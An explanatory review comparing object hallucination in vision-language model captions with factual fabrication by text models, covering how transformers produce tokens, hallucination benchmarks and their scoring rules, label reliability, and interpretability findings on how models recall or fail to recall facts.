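# Object hallucination in vision-language models and factual fabrication in text models: one phenomenon or two?

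## What are the two errors, and how do the models that make them work?

In artificial intelligence, hallucination is the usual name for output that reads fluently but is false or unsupported. Researchers use the word for systems that describe pictures and for systems that work only with text. The mistakes look quite different, and researchers dispute whether one word should cover both.

Suppose someone asks a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that takes images as well as text, to caption a photograph of a dog in a park. The model writes that a dog is running over the grass and that a car stands behind it, but the photograph shows no car. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example, in which two systems captioned the same picture of a dog. One put the dog on a chair and the other put it under an umbrella, though the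 picture contained neither object. Newer models still make this error. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six open VLMs (models whose weights anyone can download) on 5,000 photographs, and even Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 named objects that were not there.

The other error, factual fabrication, can occur without an image. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the text model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Three popular chatbots, asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year.

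The invented car is an object hallucination, in which the model names, or affirms when asked, an object that is absent from the supplied image. The invented birthday is a factual fabrication, in which the model makes a false claim about the world from memory, with no source in the input. "Memory" here means parametric knowledge, which is what training has stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses "factual fabrication" more narrowly, for claims that nobody can verify, such as an answer that attributed the extinction of a "Parisian tiger" to the Eiffel Tower. It classifies contradictions of known facts separately. The broad sense is more useful for a comparison with images, since a wrong birthday contradicts a known fact.

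### What a claim has to match

The car and the birthday are wrong by different standards. One checks the caption against the photograph, so the caption is wrong even though there may well have been a car in the park just outside the frame. Checking the birthday requires a birth certificate or something like it, because the question contains nothing to check against.

A faithfulness error is a claim that the supplied input contradicts or does not support. A factuality error is a claim that is false about the world, regardless of the input. Both vision-language models and text models can make faithfulness errors. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a text model summarises a paragraph that places the Nile's origin in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the summary places it in the "mountain ranges of central Africa".

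Either error can occur without the other. If the summary had added that the Nile flows through Khartoum, the addition would have been true but unfaithful to the paragraph, which does not mention Khartoum. And a model that accurately summarises a mistaken document repeats a falsehood while staying faithful.

Some authors treat the source text itself as the "fact", which makes factuality and faithfulness the same thing. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) keeps the two apart to distinguish source knowledge more clearly from world knowledge. An older pair of terms divides hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source. Huang and colleagues define extrinsic hallucinations as claims that cannot be verified from the source, but Kalai and colleagues use the term for claims that contradict the training data or external reality.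 Because its meaning varies this much, "extrinsic" is poorly suited to comparing the car example with the birthday example.

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction between faithfulness and factuality to VLMs. In this scheme, a VLM makes a faithfulness error if it describes apples as peaches, and a factuality error if it mistakes a photograph of the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids.

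### How a text model produces a word

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (The splitting can look odd: one version of the model Llama needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*.) The probability of a whole text is a product of probabilities for single tokens, each of which depends on the tokens before it. For a text of three tokens, with the upright bar read as "given":

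$$P(\text{the dog ran})=P(\text{the})\times P(\text{dog}\mid\text{the})\times P(\text{ran}\mid\text{the dog})$$

The model therefore repeats one calculation, which gives a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far.

Most current models do this with an architecture called the transformer. The model maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises that vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the running vector at each position as a residual stream, which the components of each layer read from and add their results to. Two kinds of component do most of the computation.

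Attention heads copy information from some positions to others. At position $i$, a head computes

$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W$ is a matrix that the model learned in training. The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to one and determine how much each position contributes. Because $j$ never exceeds $i$, a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions but not on later ones. In the birthday question, a head can carry information from the name "Kalai" to the end of the prompt, where the answer has to begin.

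Feed-forward layers transform each position separately. The output of such a layer is also a sum,

$$\sum_u n_u w_u$$

in which $n_u$ measures how strongly the vector at that position matches the $u$-th of many learned patterns, and $w_u$ is the vector that the layer adds in response. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compared this to a memory with keys and values. Each key, on this view, detects some pattern in the text so far, and the matching value favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. Later experiments have supported the comparison, and Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, describe feed-forward layers as places where models encode and retrieve factual knowledge.

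After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole model again. Each run uses only the weights and the text in the prompt, as Lincroft and colleagues point out. A chatbot that searches the web gets around this limit by adding what it finds to the prompt. The model writes a date such as "03-07" in pieces, the day before the month, and the probabilities for the month depend on the day it has already written. The model doesn't look the date up in a register of births, so the weights have to supply the right one.

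### What a vision-language model adds

A VLM produces words in the same way as a text model, but it processes an image first. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes most current VLMs as having three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model, which is the backbone.

The vision encoder divides the image into a grid of square patches, which may be 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide, and computes a vector for each patch. Developers usually train the encoder beforehand on pairs of images and texts, so that a picture and its description get similar vectors. The connector then converts the patch vectors into a form the backbone can process.

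Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, is a typical case. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its connector is a small two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into a single visual token. A photograph of 512 by 512 pixels with 16-pixel patches would give 1,024 patch vectors, which the connector would compress into 256 visual tokens. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them to the vectors in the first three layers of the backbone.

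Once the visual tokens are in the sequence, the backbone processes them much like words. In Qwen2.5-VL, the preceding generation, the patch vectors enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). The formula for an attention head is the same, but some of the positions $j$ now hold image patches. When the model writes the word after "a dog and a", its heads can draw on the patches, the user's request and the caption so far, weighted by $a_{ij}$.

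The backbone usually starts as a text model. Developers take a finished language model, attach a vision encoder and continue training on images and text together, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the dominant approach in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. For Qwen3-VL, the developers first trained the connector on about 67 billion tokens, with the encoder and the backbone frozen. In the next stage, they trained all the parts jointly on about a trillion tokens.

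Developers build VLMs on trained text models mainly because it makes training more efficient. In an experiment in *NaViL* (2025), a model that started from scratch needed more than ten times as much data as one that started from a trained language model to reach a comparable loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The VLM therefore starts with the backbone's parametric knowledge and its language prior, the probabilities it assigns to the next piece of text before the image has any influence. After "the dog ran across the", a text model already gives "grass" a far higher probability than "piano", and the captioner starts from the same weights.

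There are exceptions, and they are becoming more important. Alibaba describes its newer Qwen3.5 as natively multimodal, and *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), which builds on that model, reports that its training mixed text, images and video. Qwen3.5 still has a vision encoder that puts visual tokens into the stream of words, so it produces captions in much the same way. Wu and colleagues went further and trained models from scratch without a pre-trained vision encoder. Models of this sort were not built from a text-only model, so researchers cannot ask a backbone and the VLM the same question to see what training on images changed.

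### Four cases

Modality (image or text) and standard of truth (the input or the world) can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | The claim must match the input | The claim must match the world |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A caption adds a car to a photograph of a dog in a park (object hallucination) | A VLM takes a photograph of the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids |
| Text | A summary moves the origin of the Nile from the Great Lakes region to a mountain range | A text model gives a wrong date of birth for a scholar (factual fabrication) |

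The Louvre is the least clear of the four cases. A glass pyramid stands in the museum's courtyard, so the error may come from the model's vision as much as from its knowledge. A clearer case would be a VLM that recognises the Louvre but gives the wrong year for its opening.

The two famous errors are in opposite corners of the table, so comparing them directly changes both the modality and the standard of truth. Suppose a researcher builds a detector that catches wrong birthdays, tries it on invented cars and finds that it fails. It may fail because it cannot handle images, or because it detects something about recall from memory that has no counterpart when the evidence is in the input. In the second case it would have failed on the Nile summary too, but the researcher cannot tell from this experiment which explanation is right. A success would be more informative because the detector would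 have worked despite both changes, though the researcher would still want to rule out some shallow cue that the wrong answers happened to share.

Two comparisons are fairer. The first is between describing a photograph and summarising a written account of the same scene. In both tasks, mentioning a car that isn't in the source is a faithfulness error. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit note that the underlying tasks are alike, since finding an object in a picture and finding an answer in a passage both require the model to locate the relevant part of its context. However, the passage and the question are both made of text tokens, whereas with a picture the model has to match words to image patches.

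The other fair comparison asks the same question about a pictured entity and a named one. A researcher shows the model a photograph of the Louvre and asks when the museum opened, then asks again with the name typed out and no photograph. Both answers are judged against facts about the world, and both times the year has to come from the model's weights. The researcher also has to check that the model recognises the building, or a failure of recognition will be mistaken for a failure of memory.

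### Three ways of looking inside a model

Two wrong answers can look alike but have different causes, so much of the evidence on the two errors comes from studying the models' activations, the vectors a model computes at each layer and position. Researchers use three main techniques to read or alter these vectors.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the statement the model is processing is true. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about that property. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) cautions that high accuracy does not establish that the model uses the information.

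The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last. It applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate vector and lists the tokens with the highest scores. In a demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the layer 20 vector for "Tower" gave "France" the highest score and "Paris" the third highest. The method is approximate because later layers may replace the top token, and some information they use may never appear as a token.

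Activation patching tests for cause and effect by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. In the same demonstration, the model completed "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Copying in the activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt at that same layer changed the answer to "Paris", so the copied activation was enough to produce "Paris" in that context. If the answer had stayed the same, the information that distinguishes the two prompts would have had to be elsewhere.

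All three techniques were developed for text models, and Lin and colleagues find that such methods extend to multimodal models with moderate adjustments. Image positions are harder to handle because the vector for a patch of fur or grass need not correspond to any word. For patching, the two landmarks could be replaced with two photographs that are identical except that only one contains a car.

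## How is each error measured?

Researchers built separate tests for the two errors, and scoring methods vary between tests. On some, a model can improve its score by saying less, while others require an answer. The correct answer may come from people who labelled a photograph, an answer key or a web search. When a model does well on one kind of test and badly on another, part of the gap may therefore come from the scoring.

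### Counting objects in captions

The standard measure for captions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It uses COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which people have labelled objects from 80 categories, such as dogs, cars and benches. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) describes a typical run on 5,000 of these photographs. A model describes each picture in detail, and a script compares the objects named in the description with the picture's labels, using a dictionary of synonyms so that "puppy" counts as a dog. Any object named in the description but missing from the labels counts as a hallucination.

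CHAIR has two versions, one for single mentions (*i*, for "instance") and one for whole captions (*s*, for "sentence"):

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{false object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}\qquad\text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with at least one false object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose a model writes, "A dog chases a frisbee past a bench while a person watches from beside a car." The photograph shows four of these five objects but no car, so CHAIR$_i$ is 1/5 (20%) and CHAIR$_s$ for this single caption is 1/1 (100%). If the model then writes three more captions that each name five objects correctly, CHAIR$_i$ falls to 1/20 (5%) and CHAIR$_s$ to 1/4 (25%). Adding an invented fountain to a caption would not change either figure, because COCO has no category for fountains.

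The caption "A dog" would have scored a perfect zero on both. Each additional object a caption mentions is another chance to be wrong, so a model can lower its CHAIR$_s$ just by writing shorter captions.

Newer models score much better. In *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) had five small open models each describe 2,000 random COCO photographs and calculated a stricter version of CHAIR$_i$. Of the objects that LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, described as present, 28.2% were absent. For the other four models, all newer, the figure ranged from 5.7% (LLaVA-OneVision-2) to 8.9% (the smaller of two Qwen2.5-VL models).

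### Yes/no questions and edited images

Three other tests that researchers still use date from 2023. In POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), the model doesn't write a caption. It answers questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" with yes or no. The right answer is "yes" half the time. For the other half, the test needs objects that are absent, and it has three sets of questions, or splits, that differ in how the designers chose them:

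- In the random split, the absent object can be any category that the picture lacks.
- In the popular split, it is one of the most common objects in the whole collection.
- In the adversarial split, it is an object that often appears together with the things that the picture does show.

For a photograph of a fork beside a bowl, the question might be about a giraffe in the random split, a person in the popular split and a knife in the adversarial split. A model that relies on which objects usually appear together will reject the giraffe but may accept the knife, so a drop in accuracy from the random to the adversarial split suggests that the model is using those associations instead of the image.

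POPE removes the effect of caption length, because every model gets the same questions. But a model inclined to answer "yes" can look better than it is. One that always answers "yes" gets 50% accuracy and an F1 score (a common average of precision and recall) of 67%, so researchers also report how often a model answers "yes". POPE gives a model no way to answer that it can't tell.

AMBER combines free descriptions with yes/no questions. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) lists it among the tests that go beyond whether objects exist to cover, for example, relations and counting. AMBER also has a coverage score, the share of the labelled objects in a picture that the description mentions, so a caption as short as "A dog" would score low.

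HallusionBench consists largely of charts, maps and optical illusions, many of them in an original and an edited version. For example, the original might be a well-known illusion in which two circles of the same size look different, while in the edited version their sizes differ. A model that repeats the textbook answer will get the edited version wrong. The edited versions matter because models can answer some questions in visual benchmarks correctly without the image.

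These older tests still distinguish between models. *VIGOR* (2026) averaged each of 16 models' scores on the POPE, HallusionBench and CRPE benchmarks, and compared the averages with a measure of whether each model's attention falls on the part of the image that a concept refers to. The correlation was 0.70, so either measure predicts about half of the variation in the other. This is some evidence that the tests measure how well models use the image, though a similar correlation could arise if stronger models generally do better on both measures.

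### Object words that are not claims

CHAIR treats every object word as a claim that the object is in the picture. In October 2026 Hsu and colleagues showed how often that assumption fails. "A bench for people to sit on" mentions people but doesn't claim that any are there. The same is true of "a painting of a ship", "no cars are visible" and, with some doubt, "possibly a remote control". The researchers call such mentions non-assertive. They collected 25,497 object mentions from the captions of the five models and labelled each by what the caption claimed and whether COCO's labels included the object.

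CHAIR counted about half of the non-assertive mentions as hallucinations. THRONE, a newer metric in which a language model judges whether the caption implies that an object exists, did no better overall. It almost always recognised a plain denial but marked more than half of the hedged mentions as hallucinations.

In 2023, it hardly mattered that CHAIR wrongly flags some non-assertive mentions as hallucinations. Out of 1,000 object mentions by LLaVA-1.5, about 13 would be non-assertive, and CHAIR would wrongly flag about six of them, compared with about 280 real hallucinations. Out of 1,000 mentions by the larger Qwen2.5-VL model, about 50 would be non-assertive, and CHAIR would wrongly flag about 25 of them, compared with 63 real hallucinations. As models invent fewer objects and qualify their statements more, a larger part of the measured error is an artefact. A developer could improve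 a model's score by training it to stop writing "possibly", even if it still invented objects just as often.

CHAIR also misses errors. Measured against Hsu and colleagues' labels, it caught 92% of the hallucinations from LLaVA-1.5 but only 64–74% of those from the newer models. One possible reason is that the original CHAIR script counts an object as present if either the object labels or a human-written caption includes it, whereas Hsu and colleagues used only the object labels. If so, some of the "missed" hallucinations may be real objects that the labellers overlooked.

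### Answer keys and the option to abstain

To test recall from memory, researchers write questions with one short, stable answer and compare the model's responses with an answer key. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) include such a test, with 2,104 questions, in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. One question is about the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene. The answer in the key is 206 °C, and anything from 203 to 206 °C counts as correct. Every answer appears in Wikipedia, which developers commonly use as training text, so the models were probably trained on these facts. To make the test hard, the researchers removed any question that any of five open models had answered correctly.

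The grader, a language model, marks each answer as correct, incorrect or "not attempted". Models can rank differently depending on whether the unattempted questions are counted. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of all the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%, but o3 declined only 1.9% of the questions and GPT-5 declined 13.3%. Among the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 was right 64.3% of the time and o3 58.2%.

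Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argued that scoring without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models, and the labs that train them, to attempt every question. Its own test therefore penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, and added new ones, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

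The main result is a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. The test also has a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{abstained}}$$

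If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30, it has answered 10% of all questions wrongly, but its hallucination rate is 10/(10+30), or 25%. The rate covers only the 40 questions the model didn't get right, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

Under this definition, a model's hallucination rate can rise even when it makes no more errors. Suppose the same model learns the answers to ten questions it used to abstain on. It now has 70 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 20 abstentions, and its hallucination rate has risen to 33%. The rate is therefore informative only when reported with accuracy.

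Press reports tend to lose the distinction. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote in November that Google's model hallucinated at 4.2% "on factual questions", which most readers would take to mean that it got about one question in 24 wrong. The article also puts the model among those that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so by the formula at most 2.3% of all its answers were wrong. (The Artificial Analysis page from about the start of that month had a rate of 4% for a different model, Gemini 4 Argon, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The listing may have changed in between.)

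The same page shows that a model can be more accurate than another and still be much less likely to abstain when it lacks the right answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly.

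### Long answers with citations

People seldom use chatbots for quiz questions alone. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. A second language model plays the user and adds two follow-up questions, and the model under test has to cite a source for its factual claims. A judge, which is also a language model, extracts individual claims, searches the web, opens the cited page or PDF and decides whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim is a hallucination:

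$$H=\frac{\text{hallucinated claims}}{\text{claims extracted and checked}}$$

For programming, the judge looks for packages and functions that don't exist, and one invented function makes the whole response count as hallucinated.

The rates are far higher than on the image side. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% and GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode 53.8%. With search, they averaged 30.2% and 38.2%. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The gap between these figures and the roughly 6% for objects in captions doesn't show that text models hallucinate ten times as often, because HalluHard uses topics chosen for their obscurity, while naming a dog in a clear photograph is easy.

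HalluHard also doesn't measure factual fabrication alone. Even a true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't contain it, and misreporting a source that the model has in front of it is a faithfulness error. In one of the paper's examples, a model cites a real article about a question set with the correct title and authors, but says the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when the article stresses that the answers should *not* change over time. On the research questions, search cut GPT-5.2's rate of bad references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but cut its rate of unsupported content only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

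The choice of questions also affects the measured error rate. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about obscure but real artworks and papers and about invented ones. Models often declined to answer questions about the invented items but tended to give false answers about the obscure ones. A test that uses only invented names would therefore make models look more careful than they are.

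### What each test rewards

The scoring rules determine whether a model gains anything by staying silent or by guessing.

| Test | Who fixes the truth? | Does saying less lower the score? | When does a guess pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR$_i$ | People who labelled the photograph | No | When the extra object is likelier to be right than the model's average mention |
| POPE | People who labelled the photograph | The model has to answer yes or no | Always |
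| AA-Omniscience, net score | An answer key | Only if the model knew the answer | When it has more than an even chance of being right |
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | An answer key | No | Never |
| HalluHard | The cited source, as a model with web search reads it | No | When the extra claim is likelier to hold up than the model's average claim |

Scoring depends more on the answer format than on whether there is an image. CHAIR and HalluHard both score free text by dividing the number of false claims by the total number of claims, so a model could do well on either by making a few safe statements. Fan and colleagues partly guard against this by sampling five claims from each response, so that a long answer doesn't count more than a short one, but a model that sticks to safe claims still benefits.

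The two families of measures differ most in how they treat caution. When a model says it is unsure about a date, AA-Omniscience records an abstention without a penalty. But if the model is unsure about a shape in the background and writes "possibly a car", CHAIR may record a hallucination. In the data from Hsu and colleagues, CHAIR counted 49–59% of hedged mentions as hallucinations, depending on the model. Training a model to admit when it is unsure could therefore improve its factual score and worsen its visual one, and a researcher who looked only at the scores might conclude that the training affects the two errors in opposite ways.

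### How clean are the labels?

Labels are most reliable where the answer is short. Fan and colleagues cite an estimated error rate of about 3% for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with an answer key. Free text is harder to label. Two graduate students spent about ten hours checking some 120 claims for HalluHard. They agreed on 92.5% of the judgements about whether a source supported a claim, and the automatic judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9%. A judge that differs from people on about one claim in eight can still rank very different models correctly, but its rankings of models with similar scores are not reliable.

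Captions are no easier to label. Two people relabelled 250 of the mentions collected by Hsu and colleagues as correct claims, false claims or no claim at all. They agreed with each other on 91.8% of the mentions, and their labels matched the automatic ones on 90.9%. Among mentions that make no claim, their labels matched the automatic ones least often for hedges.

For *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (August 2026) had people write the hallucinations. Benchmarks built from the output of particular models go out of date when developers replace those models, and a random sample of outputs contains few errors of the rarer kinds. The writers produced 400 answers to questions about photographs, each with a deliberate mistake of one type, such as an invented object, a misread sign or a wrong count. With translations, the set has 1,600 of these answers across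 Chinese, English, French and Italian. The researchers added 18,400 answers from five VLMs, and three annotators marked the wrong words in each answer.

Annotators agreed most on the human-written answers and least on randomly chosen model answers. One model answer shows why agreement is difficult. A model was asked in French what a black sheep was doing, and it replied that the sheep was grazing and described its lowered head and the green lawn around it. All three annotators found hallucination in the reply but disagreed about how much. One marked the whole reply, another marked two long stretches, and the third marked four shorter ones.

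Agreement on human-written answers must be higher partly because a person who plants one mistake of a known type usually makes it easy to find. Still, Mickus and colleagues find that the human-written answers resemble the models' answers in their overall distribution and give a reasonable picture of how well detectors work. Their guidelines also settle two questions that other tests leave open. Expressions of uncertainty don't count as hallucinations, but a claim about the world that can't be confirmed from the image does, even if it is true. The second rule is a strict form of the faithfulness standard, whereas AA-Omniscience would grade a true claim of that sort as correct.

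### Do the same models do well on both?

If the two errors had a common cause, models that avoid one should also avoid the other. Cheng and colleagues ran the same 15 commercial models on several tests in late 2025, so their scores allow a rough check. One test has about 1,500 questions about images, and a response counts as accurate only if it includes the essential facts and contradicts nothing. Another is the recall test with the question about triphosgene. A third requires long answers based only on a supplied document.

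A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests rank the models. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The figures below are calculated from the published accuracy scores.

| Tests compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Image questions and recall from memory | 0.54 |
| Image questions and answers from a document | 0.54 |
| Recall from memory and answers from a document | 0.28 |

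The visual and factual rankings agree moderately, and two models cause most of the disagreement. Grok 4 ranked third on recall but fourteenth on images, while GPT-5 mini ranked fourteenth on recall but fifth on images. Without them, the correlation between images and recall rises to 0.87. There is no good reason to leave them out, but a result that depends so heavily on two of the 15 models is fragile.

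GPT-5 mini's results also show why accuracy is a poor stand-in for hallucination. It declined 67.6% of the recall questions, which made its accuracy very low. Yet it did best of any model on the measure closest to hallucination in both tests, with wrong answers to only about 16% of the recall questions and no contradiction in 65.1% of its image responses. Across all 15 models, however, the rank correlation between the share of wrong recall answers and the share of image responses with a contradiction is only 0.35, which could easily be chance with so few models.

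The agreement is also hard to interpret because the image questions test knowledge as well as vision. One shows a Mexican locomotive and asks what it is and when it was introduced. A model could recognize the locomotive and still get the year wrong, so the image test and the recall test partly measure the same thing. Many of the 15 models also come from the same few companies, and a generally stronger model will tend to do better on both tests.

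The two text tests agree less with each other (last row of the table) than either does with the image test. One would expect this if the standard of truth mattered more than the modality, since one text test checks claims against the world, the other checks them against a document, and the image test does some of both. Fifteen models are too few to establish this. A better comparison would run a pure test of object hallucination and AA-Omniscience on the same models, and score abstention the same way in both.

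## What happens inside a text model when it states a false fact?

A benchmark can show that a model got Kalai's birthday wrong, but not which part of the computation failed. Researchers have investigated this by studying how models recall facts correctly, and most explanations of fabrication point to a failure in one of the steps of that process.

### How a model recalls a fact

The prompt "Beats Music is owned by" contains a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (ownership), and the model has to supply the attribute, "Apple". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J did this on about 1,200 prompts each, all of which they completed correctly. Both models are weak by today's standards, but studies of newer models still start from the three steps this work identified.

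In the first step, feed-forward layers early in the model add stored information about Beats Music to the vector at the last token of its name. When researchers applied the logit lens to GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". To find the source of this information, they switched off either the feed-forward layers or the attention heads at that position for ten layers in a row. Switching off the early feed-forward layers reduced the share of subject-related words among the vector's top 50 tokens by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for the attention heads.

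Next, attention heads carry the relation to the last position of the prompt. Heads in the upper layers then extract from the subject's vector the attribute that fits the relation and copy it to the last position. Geva and colleagues established this order by preventing the last position from attending to the other words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the relation had its effect in earlier layers, where it lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%, while blocking the subject had its effect in later layers, where it lowered that probability by up to 60%.

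The upper attention heads select the answer from the many associations in the subject's vector. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention output of at least one layer ranked the model's eventual answer first, while the subject's vector had ranked it only about 1,000th on average.

Some heads hardly use the subject at all. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "relation heads", which attend to the words for the relation and promote attributes that fit it, almost regardless of the subject. After "is owned by", such a head would favour companies in general. This helps explain why fabricated facts are so often plausible. Even when the subject's vector contributes nothing useful, the output still leans towards answers of the right type, so a wrong birthday is at least a date. (Preliminary results suggest that in larger models the subject has more influence on these heads.)

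A more recent paper, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026), complicates the first step. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and let only a few chosen layers process the name. At the layers in between, they inserted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", it didn't need the skipped layers for this fact.

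For most facts, the model needed several layers, often with gaps between them. A second, longer route through deeper layers could usually produce the same answer. No single layer holds the fact about Merkel, so a researcher cannot tell whether a fact is missing by inspecting one place in the network.

### Never stored, or stored and out of reach?

A model may give a wrong answer because it never stored the fact during training, or because it stored the fact and failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases using only the models' answers, which let them include commercial models whose weights are secret. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

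One of their examples is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test storage, the researchers gave a model the article's text up to the missing name and asked it to continue the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right in more than half of its attempts on at least one task.

To test recall, they removed the article and asked the model four questions. They asked twice, in different words, where Oasis played their first gig, and twice which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. They counted a fact as known only if the model was right more than half the time on all four questions.

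The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they had to answer at once. They still missed 11–12% when they could "think", or write intermediate text before answering. Smaller models had stored fewer of the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

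Recall was worst where the question differed most from what the model had probably seen in training. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. Reversing the question also reduced recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the direction of the original text, but 74% when the question was reversed. The reverse questions were no harder than the forward ones in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise a link that they failed to produce.

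Thinking let models trained to do it recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled, and at most about 20% of those they had not stored. This is further evidence that storage and recall are separate, because thinking should have helped more evenly if it only gave a model more chances to guess.

However, the test probably exaggerates the gap. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions, so borderline facts tend to be classed as "stored but not recalled". The storage tasks also supply about a hundred words of the original article. Calderon and colleagues removed facts that a model could guess from this context, but the context may still help. Wikipedia is also a favourable case because it is a standard training text. It is still quite likely that a model never stored a scholar's birthday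 that appears on a few obscure web pages, if anywhere.

### When the right answer loses at the output

A model can also get as far as retrieving some trace of the right answer and then write a different one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for such cases in eight open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about, for example, where a person was born. They studied the first token of the answer, just before the model writes it. (The figures below come from a revised version of the paper, which corrected an error in how the first version read the final layer.)

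A failure counted as "readable" if the right token scored higher in the middle layers than every one of up to eight decoys. The decoys were answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other cities, so encoding only that the answer was a city was not enough. With the logit lens, 23–42% of failures were readable. With a trained probe, 27–31% were, compared with 10–15% for a control probe trained on random labels, which is close to the one in nine expected by chance with eight decoys. The signal is real, but the methods often disagreed about which failures were readable. The logit lens, a corrected version of it and the probe all agreed on only 10–16% of failures.

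What the model writes depends on the final scores. If $z_a$ is the score of the right token and $z_b$ the score of its strongest rival, the margin is

$$M=z_a-z_b,\qquad z_a=h\cdot w_a,\qquad z_b=h\cdot w_b$$

where $h$ is the final vector and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the directions that the unembedding matrix assigns to the two tokens. The right token wins if $M$ is positive. Suppose the city where someone was born scores 14 and another city scores 15. The margin is −1, and a model that always picks the top token names the wrong city, even though the right one came close.

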